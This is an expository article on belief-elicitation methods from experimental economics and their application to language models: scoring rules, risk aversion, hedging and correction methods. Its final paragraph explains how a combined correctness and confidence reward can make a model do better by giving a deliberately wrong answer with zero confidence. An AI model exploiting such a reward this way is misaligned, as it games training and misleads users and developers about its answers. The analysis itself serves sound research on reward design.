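# Belief elicitation methods from experimental economics applied to language models

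## Belief elicitation and what is asked of a language model

Belief elicitation means getting respondents to state how probable they think an event is, usually under a payment rule that makes the honest answer the most profitable one. Experimental economists developed most of its methods for laboratory studies in which people invest money or play games against one another. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use the same methods on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

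Economists want a separate measure of belief because actions alone do not reveal it. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may think rain unlikely, or may think it likely and not mind getting wet. The same problem arises with language models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be trying not to burden the user, and a developer would need a different remedy in each case.

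### Credence and report

A person's credence that it will rain tomorrow is her degree of belief that it will, expressed as a number p between 0 and 1. Her report is the number r that she states when asked. The notation comes from *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a survey of the field. Every method in the survey is meant to make r equal p, or at least to produce a report from which the experimenter can work out p.

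Feelings of conviction are hard to put on a scale, so economists define credence through a comparison. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a person has credence p in an event if she finds a prize that she receives if the event happens exactly as good as the same prize with a known chance p. For example, her credence in rain is 0.7 if she does not care whether she gets £10 if it rains or £10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 70 red and 30 white balls is red.

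A person's reported probability can differ from their credence for ordinary reasons. Charness and colleagues point out that if a question takes effort and nobody pays for the answer, people may fall back on a default or a conspicuous number. They may also change their answer to look better or to justify something they have already done. Someone who has just talked her friends into a picnic might believe the chance of rain is 0.5 and report 0.2.

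### Paying for the answer

The idea of using money to elicit beliefs came from the philosophy of probability. Working independently in the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed that the bets a person will accept show her probability for an event. In *Foresight*, the English version of a 1937 essay, de Finetti (1992) tied rational belief to odds that never expose a person to a certain loss. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, built on a suggestion from de Finetti and turned bets into a way of asking people about their probabilities.

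Savage gives the example of a person about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. The experimenter asks her to pick one and offers her a dollar if it is good. He also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so the dollar is all she has to gain from her choice. If she picks the brown egg, she thinks it is more likely to be good. Savage preferred this method to asking her directly because he doubted that answers to direct questions had anything to do with how people would act under uncertainty.

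Not every payment does the job. Suppose an experimenter pays £r if it rains and £(1 − r) if it stays dry. The rule looks fair, since a high report earns more when rain comes. But a woman with a credence of 0.7 expects, in pounds,

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which keeps rising with r. Her best report is 1, worth 70p on average, while the honest 0.7 earns her 58p. The rule pays her to exaggerate.

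A method is incentive compatible when a respondent of the assumed kind does best by reporting her true credence, r = p. The proof assumes something about what the respondent wants and how she treats risk. Even a respondent who fits these assumptions, knows her credence and wants the money may not see from a long payoff table that the truthful report would earn the most. This is Charness and colleagues' main complaint about the more sophisticated methods. Behavioral incentive compatibility is the stronger requirement that real respondents, when told the incentives, report truthfully. This has to be tested with data, because no derivation can establish it.

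### Expected utility and risk aversion

The calculation above assumed that she cares only about the average amount of money. An exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows what happens when that is false. A man has only £1. For 40p he can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and his credence in rain is 0.5. Buying the ticket leaves him with £1.60 if it rains and £0.60 if it doesn't. That averages £1.10, more than the £1 he has now, so a risk-neutral person, who ranks options by their average payoff, would buy it.

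Now suppose that owning £n is worth log n to him, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The utility of an outcome is its worth to a person, and expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by credence. Since log 1.6 is about 0.47 and log 0.6 about −0.51, buying has an expected utility of about −0.02. Keeping the pound gives log 1 = 0, so he declines the bet even though it would make him richer on average. Economists call a person risk averse if he prefers a sure sum to a lottery with the same average payoff.

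Risk aversion distorts the simplest way of measuring belief with bets, which is to treat the highest price someone will pay for a ticket worth £1 if an event happens as their credence in that event. Suppose a man has £1, log utility and a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. If he buys the ticket for c pounds, he ends up with 2 − c if it rains and 1 − c if it does not. He is indifferent when (2 − c)(1 − c) = 1, which gives c ≈ 0.38, so an observer would record his credence as 0.38. The error is this large because he has so little money (with £1,000 he would pay 49.99p), but any method that pays in money has the same problem, since the same report can come from a low credence or from a dislike of risk.

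### What a language model does

A language model, for this purpose, is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. A setting called temperature controls how predictable the draw is, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

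Developers train such a system in two stages. In the first, they feed it a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This is the logarithmic scoring rule from Healy's list of rules that reward honest probabilities, so the first stage pushes the model towards accurate probabilities, but these are probabilities about text rather than about events such as the weather. In the second stage, people, other models or automatic checks score whole answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Yamin and colleagues warn that this stage may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

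An experimenter who wants to know about rain can therefore look at three different outputs.

One possible measure of a model's belief is its next-token probability, but this can differ from the model's credence. Suppose a prompt contains a weather report and asks whether it will rain tomorrow, yes or no, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. A sensible forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and has to choose one word will choose "yes" nearly every time. A model that has learned to continue text as that forecaster would could give "yes" a probability of 0.95 while everything else in its output fits a 70% chance of rain.

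Experimenters can also elicit a verbalized probability, a report in words or digits such as "70%". The digits are tokens too, so a second run of the same prompt may well end in "65%". Each report is therefore a draw from a distribution. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) addresses this by asking the question five times and averaging the answers.

The remaining output is a choice between described options. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets that win k points if an event occurs and lose one point if it does not. A risk-neutral respondent with credence p accepts when kp − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/(k + 1). With k at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound on the credence. A respondent who accepts the bet at k = 9 and refuses it at k = 4 has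 a credence between 10% and 20%, provided that its choices switch only once, from refusal to acceptance, as k rises. Weaker models often fail to meet this condition. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting met it every time. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning met it in 71% of cases when the problem had no features to weigh, and in 45% when it had five.

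The three outputs may not agree, so it is fair to ask whether a model has a credence at all. Smolin and Wilder assume a single hidden number for each case, infer it from some of a model's outputs, and check whether it predicts the rest. If it does, it is useful to call that number a degree of belief. It did for the most capable models they tested. We can speak of a model's credence in this sense without taking a view about its inner life.

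### A payoff in the prompt and a reward in training

An in-prompt payoff is a statement in the prompt that the model will receive a payment, such as £10 if its forecast proves accurate. Unlike a person in a paid experiment, the model receives no money. The statement is input text, and it can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A reward in training is a number that a program computes from the model's output and uses to change the model's parameters. It works whether or not the prompt mentions it, and its effect lasts into later conversations, whereas an in-prompt payoff leaves the parameters unchanged.

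The argument for honest reporting depends on whether the scoring rule is used in training or only described in the prompt. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of days of rain forecasts, using a rule that, unlike the one above, gives the highest average score when the forecast matches the true chance of rain. Training then pushes the model's forecasts towards how often rain followed the same evidence. This argument assumes that the training works, but it assumes nothing about the model's preferences. With a payoff described in the prompt, the argument also assumes that the model will give the answer that maximizes that payoff. That might hold because the model follows instructions well, or because its training text contains many people who try to make money, but it might not hold. Yamin and colleagues don't assume any particular utility for a model because they consider such an assumption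 hard to justify, and they add that credible incentives are difficult to create in a simulation. When they described a squared-error penalty in the prompt, most of their models' reports changed no more than they did between repeated runs of the question without the penalty.

Stating a payoff in a prompt resembles a method Savage described, which is to ask a person what she would do if someone offered her a bet on an event. He placed this method between asking her how probable she thinks the event is and watching her bet on it, and he considered it a compromise between economy and rigor for finding out how people behave. A person can answer by considering how much she likes real dollars, but it is an open question whether a model has anything comparable to draw on.

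A language model is easier to question than a person in one respect, because the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh context with no trace of the earlier ones. Savage gives the example of a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, asking him to choose between the other two no longer shows how he ranked them, because he now has a swim coming. Asking people for their beliefs can also change their later behavior. In some of the experiments that Charness and colleagues review, people played a game differently after being asked for their beliefs, and in others they did not. To avoid such effects, Yamin and colleagues collect a model's beliefs and decisions in separate contexts. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses a belief prompt that contains the evidence and the event but doesn't mention actions or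 payoffs.

Starting again in a fresh context makes it less clear whether a report describes the model in general or only one run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason several times about the same case, then sampled several probability reports from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that preceded them. A report of 0.7 may therefore describe only a run whose reasoning began with the barometer, while an average over fresh contexts describes the model in general.

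To evaluate an elicitation method for a given respondent, we need to know whether the argument for truthful reporting holds, given what the respondent wants and how it handles risk, and what respondents reported when experimenters tried the method. Answering one question does not answer the other. People who satisfy every premise of the argument can still misread the payoff table. A language model that satisfies none of the premises, and has no use for £10, may still produce a sensible probability such as 0.7 because sensible forecasts were common in its training text.

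## The quadratic scoring rule and its distortion by risk aversion

The rule in the last section that paid £r for rain and £(1 − r) for a dry day rewarded exaggeration. The quadratic scoring rule, or QSR, makes honesty the better choice by putting squares into the payment. For a report r, the experimenter pays, in pounds,

1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs,
1 − r² if it does not.

The respondent in effect starts with £1 and loses the squared distance between her report and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Forecasters call that squared distance the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published a version of it in 1950. The QSR is the most common proper scoring rule, according to Charness and colleagues. A scoring rule is proper if its expected payment is highest when the respondent's report r equals her belief p.

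Take again the woman with a credence of 0.7 in rain. If she reports 0.7, she gets 91p if it rains and 51p if it stays dry, which averages 79p. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she gets £1 or nothing, which averages 70p. For any credence and any report, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains r. It is zero when r = p and lowers the payment everywhere else, so a respondent who cares about her average payment does best by reporting her credence.

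### The price of a wrong report

Under the same formula, a wrong report costs (r − p)². With £1 at stake, an error of ten percentage points costs 1p, and an error of five points costs a quarter of a penny. The honest report earns the most, but reports some way off earn almost as much, which is called the flat-payoff problem.

The payments in a real experiment can be tiny. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, gave their participants a table of the two payments for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. The top payment was 10,000 points, worth 1.25 guilders or about 56 US cents. A student with a credence of 80% who reported 80% would get 9,600 points if the event occurred and 3,600 if it did not. If she reported 70%, she would get 9,100 or 5,100 points. She would lose 100 points on average by doing so, or about half a cent.

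Paying people by the QSR may not make them more careful, because a careless estimate lowers their payment only slightly. Sonnemans and Offerman tested this with wheels of fortune, each partly blue and partly yellow in an unknown proportion. Participants could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel, at a little over three seconds a spin, before estimating the chance of blue. The 23 participants paid by the QSR did not watch significantly more spins than the 33 who received a flat fee, and their estimates were no more accurate. Both groups worked hard, so there was little room for improvement. The result might be different if participants had to divide their attention between the belief question and another paid task.

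The cost of an error rises only in proportion to the prize. With £100 at stake, a ten-point error costs £1. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, conclude that precise reports require substantial payoffs, and note that some earlier experiments gave participants only 10 cents from which to deduct the penalties.

### Why risk aversion pulls the report towards one half

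The student who reports 70% instead of 80% loses 500 points if the event occurs and gains 1,500 if it doesn't. This lowers her average payment by 100 points but narrows the gap between her two possible payments from 6,000 points to 4,000. A risk-averse person will therefore want to move her report somewhat toward 50%.

The gap between the two payments is 2r − 1 pounds. If a respondent moves her report a small amount d from the honest one towards one half, she narrows the gap by 2d and lowers her average payment by d². When d is 0.01, the gap shrinks by 2p and she loses a hundredth of a penny on average. Someone who is even slightly risk averse will therefore move her report a little towards one half. At r = 0.5 the gap disappears, and she gets 75p either way. Andersen and colleagues call 50% a magnet for risk-averse respondents.

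To find how far a given respondent goes, let u(x) be the utility of receiving x pounds. She chooses r to maximize

p·u(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)·u(1 − r²).

A slightly higher r raises the first payment at the rate 2(1 − r) and lowers the second at the rate 2r. At the best report the two effects on her expected utility cancel out. Writing u′ for marginal utility, the worth of a little more money, this gives

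p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] × [u′(1 − r²) / u′(1 − (1 − r)²)].

The left side is the odds of her credence, and r/(1 − r) is the odds of her report. For a risk-neutral respondent, an extra penny is worth the same whether or not the event occurs, so the last factor is 1 and the report equals the credence. When a risk-averse respondent reports more than one half, she is paid less if the event does not occur, so an extra penny is worth more to her in that case. The last factor is then above 1, and the odds of her report must be lower than the odds of her credence. By the same argument, a credence below one half produces a report that is too high.

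Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under a broad class of proper scoring rules, risk-averse respondents shade their reports toward one half, and that more risk-averse respondents shade further. Reports are undistorted only when the respondent's credence is exactly one half or the respondent is completely certain.

Square-root utility gives a concrete case. With u(x) = √x the condition becomes

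p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] × √[(1 − (1 − r)²) / (1 − r²)].

A credence of 0.8 has odds of 4. The right side equals 4 when r is about 0.737, so this respondent reports that instead of 0.8. She gets 93p if the event happens and 46p if it doesn't, whereas an honest report would get her 96p or 36p. She gives up 0.4p on average.

The distortion also depends on how the experimenter sets the payments, and the effect varies with the utility function. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that with square-root utility, or any other function with constant relative risk aversion, multiplying all the payments by the same number doesn't change the report, so the respondent reports 0.74 whether the prize is £1 or £100. Adding a fixed sum does change it. If she also receives £1 for turning up and counts it together with the other payments, her report rises to about 0.77. With exponential utility, a fixed sum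 makes no difference, but larger stakes increase the distortion. An experimenter who raises the stakes to overcome the flat-payoff problem may therefore get more distorted reports.

When there are three or more possible outcomes, risk aversion compresses the reports, bringing the ratio between any two of them closer to 1. It also makes the reports depend on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities. Suppose a respondent with square-root utility thinks three horses are equally likely to win. If the experimenter asks for all three probabilities at once, she reports one third for each. If the experimenter instead scores each horse separately, as a win-or-lose event, she reports about 0.37 for each, and her reports add up to 1.12 instead of 1.

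### Measuring the distortion and undoing it

If the distortion is systematic, an experimenter can measure it and correct for it. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, do this separately for each respondent. They first collect her QSR reports for events whose probabilities she knows, such as a draw from an urn with a stated mix of balls. These reports give a curve that maps known probabilities to reports. They then ask about the events of interest, whose probabilities she hasn't been told, and use the curve to convert her reports back into probabilities. If she reported 0.74 when the known probability was 0.8, a later report of 0.74 about an uncertain event is corrected to a credence of 0.8. The experimenter doesn't need to specify the respondent's utility function. The curve also captures probability weighting, the tendency to give small probabilities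 too much weight in a decision and large ones too little.

Sonnemans and Offerman used an early form of the method in 2001. Their 21 students saw series of 20 coin tosses and judged how likely each series was to have come from a false coin, one that tended to repeat its last outcome. In the second part, each student made nine choices from a list of 21 pairs of payments, taken from the QSR table without the corresponding percentages. The chance of receiving the first payment in the chosen pair varied from 10% to 90% across the choices, and the student knew it each time. If a student picked the pair for a 70% report when the chance was 80%, the experimenters took that student's 70% reports about coins to mean a credence of 80%.

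Three students were excluded because their choices did not rise steadily with the chances, which made their curves impossible to invert. For the rest, correcting for risk aversion changed little. The corrected probability was within five percentage points of the report in 79% of the judgments, and the average gap was 3.6 points. On average, students reported a 60.8% probability that the coin was false. The correction lowered this to 60.3%, but a perfect reasoner would have reported 45.9%. In this experiment, mistakes in judging the coins distorted the reports far more than risk aversion did.

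Andersen and colleagues came to a different conclusion with much larger payments. They recruited 140 students in the week before the 2008 US presidential election, asked about half of them for QSR reports on the election and other events, and set the top payment at $100. The same students also made 45 choices between pairs of lotteries with known chances, which the researchers used to estimate risk aversion and beliefs together in one statistical model. The beliefs they inferred after allowing for risk aversion were very different from the reports taken at face value. The size of the payments may explain part of the disagreement, because a person has little reason to insure against losing a few cents. The methods also differed. Sonnemans and Offerman compared reports with choices over the very same payments, while Andersen and colleagues relied on a model of how people choose, so the accuracy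 of their corrected figures depends on that model.

People report exactly one half more often than the smooth curves above predict. Offerman and colleagues gave 93 participants known probabilities from 0.05 to 1 and found that 15.3% of the reports were exactly one half, when honest reporting would have produced 5%. A risk-averse person with a smooth utility function reports exactly one half only if that is her credence. Now consider a respondent who gives double weight to whichever outcome pays her less. She earns less on a dry day if her report is above one half and less on a rainy day if it is below, so the extra weight switches from one outcome to the other at 0.5. As a result, she reports exactly one half for every credence between one third and two thirds, and no correction can recover her credence from that report. Andersen and colleagues warn that such a jump in weight at 0.5 can ruin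 attempts to infer beliefs when people weight probabilities strongly, although they did not find strong weighting in their own sample.

The correction of Offerman and colleagues also assumes that a person distorts her reports in the same way whether she knows the probability or has to judge it. Andersen and colleagues note that the method relies on this assumption to stay simple. The 2009 experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Participants judged events that concerned how stocks had performed, and their reports for an event and for its parts did not add up as probabilities should. The correction reduced these violations but did not remove them. The payment rule caused some of the failure to add up, as with the 1.12 for the horses, but the rest must have another source, perhaps a dislike of betting on unknown odds.

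### Payment rules for a known risk attitude

The experimenter can change the payments instead of correcting the reports. If a respondent's utility function is u, the experimenter computes the ordinary QSR score and pays the sum whose utility equals that score. With square-root utility, that sum is the square of the score, so an honest report of 0.8 earns 92p or 13p instead of 96p or 36p. The utilities of 92p and 13p are 0.96 and 0.36, so the respondent faces the ordinary QSR in units of utility and reports honestly. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, who set out this remedy, point out that it needs precise knowledge of u. Experimenters measure risk attitudes with error, and a person's emotional state can change those attitudes.

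Whether a rule is proper therefore depends on the respondent as well as on the payments. Even the rule that paid £r or £(1 − r) is proper for a respondent with logarithmic utility who ignores her other wealth, because she maximizes p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), which is highest at r = p.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) works out the whole family of proper rules for respondents with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more risk aversion. Such a respondent wants the lowest possible average of the transformed payment, e^(−θx). Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for her exactly when the transformed payments come from the tangent lines of a positive, concave (arch-shaped) curve. Each report selects the line that touches the curve above that report, and the line's heights at 0 and 1 are the transformed payments for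 the two outcomes. Its height above her credence p is therefore her average transformed payment. Since every tangent lies on or above the curve, she gets the lowest average by choosing the line that touches at p, which means reporting p.

For example, a respondent with θ = 2 and a credence of 0.8 reports 0.67 under the ordinary QSR. A rule from Liu and Saona's family instead pays −½ log(1 − 0.865q), where q is the ordinary QSR score. Payments still range from nothing to £1, but her best report is now 0.8, which earns her 89p if the event happens and 19p if it doesn't.

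Apart from reports of complete certainty, the only scoring rules that are proper for every value of the risk-attitude parameter θ pay either a fixed sum whatever the report, or one fixed sum if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't. These rules can reveal that a person thinks rain is more likely than not, but they cannot distinguish a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9. An experimenter who pays in money and wants an exact probability therefore has to know something about the respondent's attitude to risk. Paying in chances of winning a prize is a way to avoid this. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that people respond to a quadratic scoring rule with such payments as though their utility were linear.

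Liu and Saona also ask a question that bears on the flat-payoff problem, which is what rule, with all payments between nothing and £1, makes a respondent willing to pay the most for research before reporting. Suppose she is risk neutral, her starting belief is 0.5, and research would move it to 0.8 or 0.2. Under the QSR, research raises her expected payment from 75p to 84p, so she would spend at most 9p on it. A rule that pays £1 if the outcome falls on the side of one half that she reported, and nothing otherwise, raises it from 50p to 80p, so she would spend up to 30p. For risk-averse respondents, too, they find an optimal rule that treats all reports on the same side of the starting belief alike. Honesty is still a best report under such a rule, but so is any other report on the same side of her starting belief, so she has no incentive to state her exact belief.

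### Correcting a language model's reports

To apply the method of Offerman and colleagues to a language model, an experimenter would first describe an urn with 80 red balls out of 100, set out the QSR payments and ask for the probability of red. She would repeat the question many times in fresh contexts, do the same for other mixes of balls, and average the answers for each mix to get a curve of the model's reports against the true probabilities. She would then ask about rain under the same payments and use the curve to find the urn probability for which the model gives the same report.

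The urn questions may be too easy for this purpose. The prompt contains the numbers 80 and 100, so a model can reply "80%" without the payments affecting its answer. The curve would then show no distortion, and it would not indicate how the model answers questions about rain, where the prompt contains no such number to copy. Sonnemans and Offerman's version avoids this problem because the respondent chooses between pairs of payments without seeing the corresponding percentages. The experimenter could also describe the urn indirectly, for instance as several batches of balls that the model has to add up.

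Before correcting reports for risk aversion, a researcher should check that the payments affect them, since the squared-error penalty in Yamin and colleagues' prompts mostly had no effect. If a model ignores the payments, it isn't shading its reports in response to them, and a correction based on its behavior in another task would distort good reports.

Models do show something like a risk attitude when choosing between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation of that return, and made them answer with a single token. All twelve were risk averse, to degrees that differed between developers. Each model's ranking of the assets was fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences was not. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model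 attached to it, and adding a third, plainly worse asset could shift the strength of preference between the first two.

This instability matters because the correction depends on the strength of risk aversion. Suppose a model's choices fit exponential utility with θ = 2, in units of the top payment, and it reports 0.67 for rain. The correction gives a credence of 0.80. If the wording of the rain question induced a θ of 1 instead, the correct figure would be 0.74. If the model ignored risk when answering that question, its credence was 0.67, and the correction added an error of 13 percentage points. The correction also amplifies noise. With θ = 2, it turns a random error of two points in a report near 0.5 into an error of about four points.

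The risk attitude would also have to be consistent across stakes, though the reports themselves may change. A respondent with exponential utility whose θ is 1 for a £1 prize should report about 0.72 for a credence of 0.8, and about 0.67 when the prize doubles. One with square-root utility should report 0.74 both times. An experimenter could therefore run the urn questions at several stakes, in several wordings and with the options in different orders, and see whether one utility function fits all the answers. If none does, the safest course is to keep the stakes and the wording identical in the urn and rain questions, as Offerman and colleagues do with people. Even then, the experimenter must assume that the model treats a stated chance and a judged one alike. Buchanan and Foster's estimates would be a weak substitute for the urn test, since they come from one-token choices between assets,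 and a model that reasons at length before stating a probability may behave differently.

Experimenters can change a model's risk attitude by training it further, which they cannot do with people. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model so that its choices closely matched a risk attitude they had picked in advance. In principle a researcher could give a model a known θ and use a payment rule that is proper for that θ under Liu and Saona's theory, or train the model to be risk neutral and use the ordinary QSR. She would have to show that an attitude learned from choices between investments carries over to probability reports, and check that the training had not changed the model's credences, for instance by comparing its reports without payment before and after.

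## Hedging when the respondent has another stake

The last section assumed that the respondent earns money only from the scoring rule. In many experiments, her earnings also depend on the event itself, because the experimenter asks for her belief about the event that determines how her investment or game turns out. She can then hedge by moving her report away from her true belief to insure against a bad outcome in the investment or game.

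Suppose a woman with square-root utility has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The QSR pays her up to £1, and a friend has promised her another £1 if it rains. Without the friend's promise she would report 0.5, the one uncertain credence that risk aversion does not distort. With it, she chooses r to maximize

0.5 × √(2 − (1 − r)²) + 0.5 × √(1 − r²).

Her best report satisfies (1 − r)² = 2r², so r = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41. An honest report of 0.5 would leave her with £1.75 if it rains and 75p if it doesn't, while the lower report leaves her with £1.66 and 83p. She gives up 0.7p on average to have more money on the dry day, when she has least. If the friend had promised £3 instead of £1, she would report one third. If the £1 came on a dry day instead, she would report 0.59.

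A risk-neutral woman would ignore the promise, since it pays the same whatever she reports. A risk-averse woman who thought about all her money would ignore it almost entirely. If the same woman has £10 in her purse and counts it alongside the other payments, she reports 0.49.

Some experimenters try to prevent hedging by making the belief payment small compared with the other payoffs. The respondent then has little reason to change her main decision for the sake of the score, but she can still hedge through her report. If the QSR in the example pays at most 10p and the woman again ignores her purse, each point of shading insures her less, so she shades further and her report falls to 0.23.

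### A respondent who can also bet

In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and an experiment to study how scoring rules bias reports when the payments rise, when the respondent has a financial stake in the event, and when she can hedge by taking another action. Their theory covers all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse respondents, and they found complex distortions.

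A further action can be very damaging under the QSR. If a respondent raises her report from r to r + d, for a small d, her payment rises by about 2d(1 − r) if it rains and falls by about 2dr if it doesn't. She would get the same result by buying 2d tickets that each pay £1 if it rains, at a price of r each. Raising her report is therefore equivalent to buying rain tickets at a price that rises as she buys more.

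Now suppose a bookmaker buys and sells the same tickets at 40p, in any quantity. A risk-averse woman with a credence of 0.7 buys tickets from the scoring rule until its price reaches 40p and buys the rest from the bookmaker, so she reports 0.4. A woman with a credence of 0.2 also reports 0.4, matching the bookmaker's price, but she sells tickets to the bookmaker.

### When people hedge

Real participants rarely hedge this thoroughly. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) ran the first direct tests of hedging in *Belief elicitation in experiments*. In one, 60 students in London played a game in which a first mover could take a safe 10 points for each player or trust a second mover. The second mover could repay trust with 14 points each, or keep 17 and leave the first mover 7. Before choosing as first movers, the students guessed how many of the nine others in their session would repay trust,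 and they earned up to 15 points for the guess under a QSR.

Half of the students received both payments, so they could trust and insure themselves with a pessimistic guess. The other half received only one, chosen at random, at double the exchange rate. The two groups behaved almost identically: 16 of 30 trusted in the first group and 17 of 30 in the second. Those who trusted guessed on average that 6.13 of the others would repay their trust in the first group and 6.18 in the second. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, though eight of the 30 students who could hedge said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk, which is the ordinary shading described in the last section.

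The reason may be that subjects had little to gain from hedging. At the degrees of risk aversion that experimenters usually find, it was worthwhile in this game only for a narrow range of beliefs. Blanco and colleagues therefore designed a second game, played in Copenhagen, in which the hedge was obvious. Two players each chose X or Y. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing. Otherwise the one who chose X got 16 points and the other got 14. Each player also guessed the other's choice and stated how sure she was. The most confident guess earned 15 points if right and nothing if wrong. A player who chose X and guessed with the most confidence that her partner would also choose X was sure to get at least 15 points.

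The experimenters paid 40 students for both tasks, and 13 of them made a choice and a confident guess that hedged each other. Of the 74 students paid for one randomly chosen task, 12 did so. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test). The questionnaires give clearer evidence of hedging, because 15 of the 40 explained the hedge in their own words, compared with only 2 of the 74.

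Some students who saw the hedge turned it down. A few said they preferred the gamble. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed X, hoping to win 29 points. These students may have reported their credence honestly, but the payment rule had changed it. An experimenter who looked only for choices and guesses that insure each other would miss this effect.

Blanco and colleagues also ran a version with a simpler guess and the option of a safe guess with a guaranteed payment. Hedging almost disappeared. Many students took the safe guess, although hedging was better for players with an ordinary risk-averse utility function. Perhaps they stopped looking once they had found one easy way to reduce their risk. A calculation like the one that gave 0.41 can therefore show that a person has a reason to hedge, but not whether she will notice it.

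### Paying for one task at random

The usual remedy, which Blanco and colleagues used as their comparison treatment, is to announce that the experimenter will pay for only one task, picked at random. In the rain example, a coin decides whether the woman gets the friend's promise or the QSR payment. Her expected utility is then half of a term that doesn't contain r plus half of her expected utility from the QSR alone, so she reports 0.5 again. At other credences she still shades her report towards one half, because the draw removes only the incentive to hedge.

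The remedy assumes that people evaluate the draw by expected utility. Four students in the Copenhagen groups that were paid for one randomly chosen task apparently did not. They understood the rules and still chose and guessed the same letter, because this guaranteed that exactly one of their two tasks would pay, giving them a known 50% chance of winning. If a student chose X and guessed Y, her chance of winning was the probability that her partner chose Y, which she had no way of knowing. People who dislike unknown odds may prefer the known 50%.

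Paying for one task at random also fails when the belief question depends on what the respondent chose. Suppose a student taking a multiple-choice test thinks that A is right with probability 0.4 and is certain that D is wrong. A right answer pays £1, a quadratic scoring rule pays up to £2 for her stated probability that her answer is right, and a coin decides which of the two payments she receives. If she answers A and reports 0.4, her expected payments are 40p for the answer and £1.52 for the report, which average 96p. If she answers D and reports 0, they are nothing and £2, which average £1, so she does better by giving an answer she knows is wrong.

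*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) works out which questions an experimenter can pay for without this happening. The payment must make the honest report uniquely best and leave the respondent's best choices unchanged, whatever she believes. Such a payment exists for the multiple-choice test. If the QSR pays at most £1, an honest student who is right with probability p expects 1 + p² pounds from the two tasks, halved by the coin toss. This amount rises with p, so she gives her best answer.

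For other questions, no such payment exists. Suppose a student takes a two-question test that pays by the number of right answers. She thinks A and B are equally likely on the first question, and believes her answer to the second is right exactly when A is. If she picks A, she will get both right or both wrong, and if she picks B, she will get exactly one right. Her expected score is 1 either way, but her probability of getting at least one right is 0.5 with A and 1 with B. If a QSR with a top payment of £1 also rewards her for reporting that probability, she expects 75p from it with A and £1 with B. She therefore picks B, and would still do so if she thought A slightly more likely. Pęski and Stewart prove, under mild conditions, that no other payment avoids this problem for questions about whether a score exceeds a cutoff.

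Questions about the expected payoff do not have this problem, and neither do questions about how much the respondent would pay to have her choice replaced with the one that turns out to be best. Pęski and Stewart call such questions aligned with the decision, because the answers move with the payoff the respondent is already trying to increase. Studies of overconfidence instead often ask people how likely they are to be above the median, or pay them for guessing their rank. In one well-known experiment on competition, participants received a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four, so someone who expected not to win could have done badly on purpose and guessed that she was last.

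The arithmetic of the multiple-choice test also applies when a developer trains a language model with one reward for right answers and another, based on the QSR, for accurate confidence. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability p. If the maximum confidence reward is more than 1/(1 − p) times the answer reward, the model earns more on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0 than by giving its best answer and reporting p. On hard questions, where p is small, 1/(1 − p) is close to 1.

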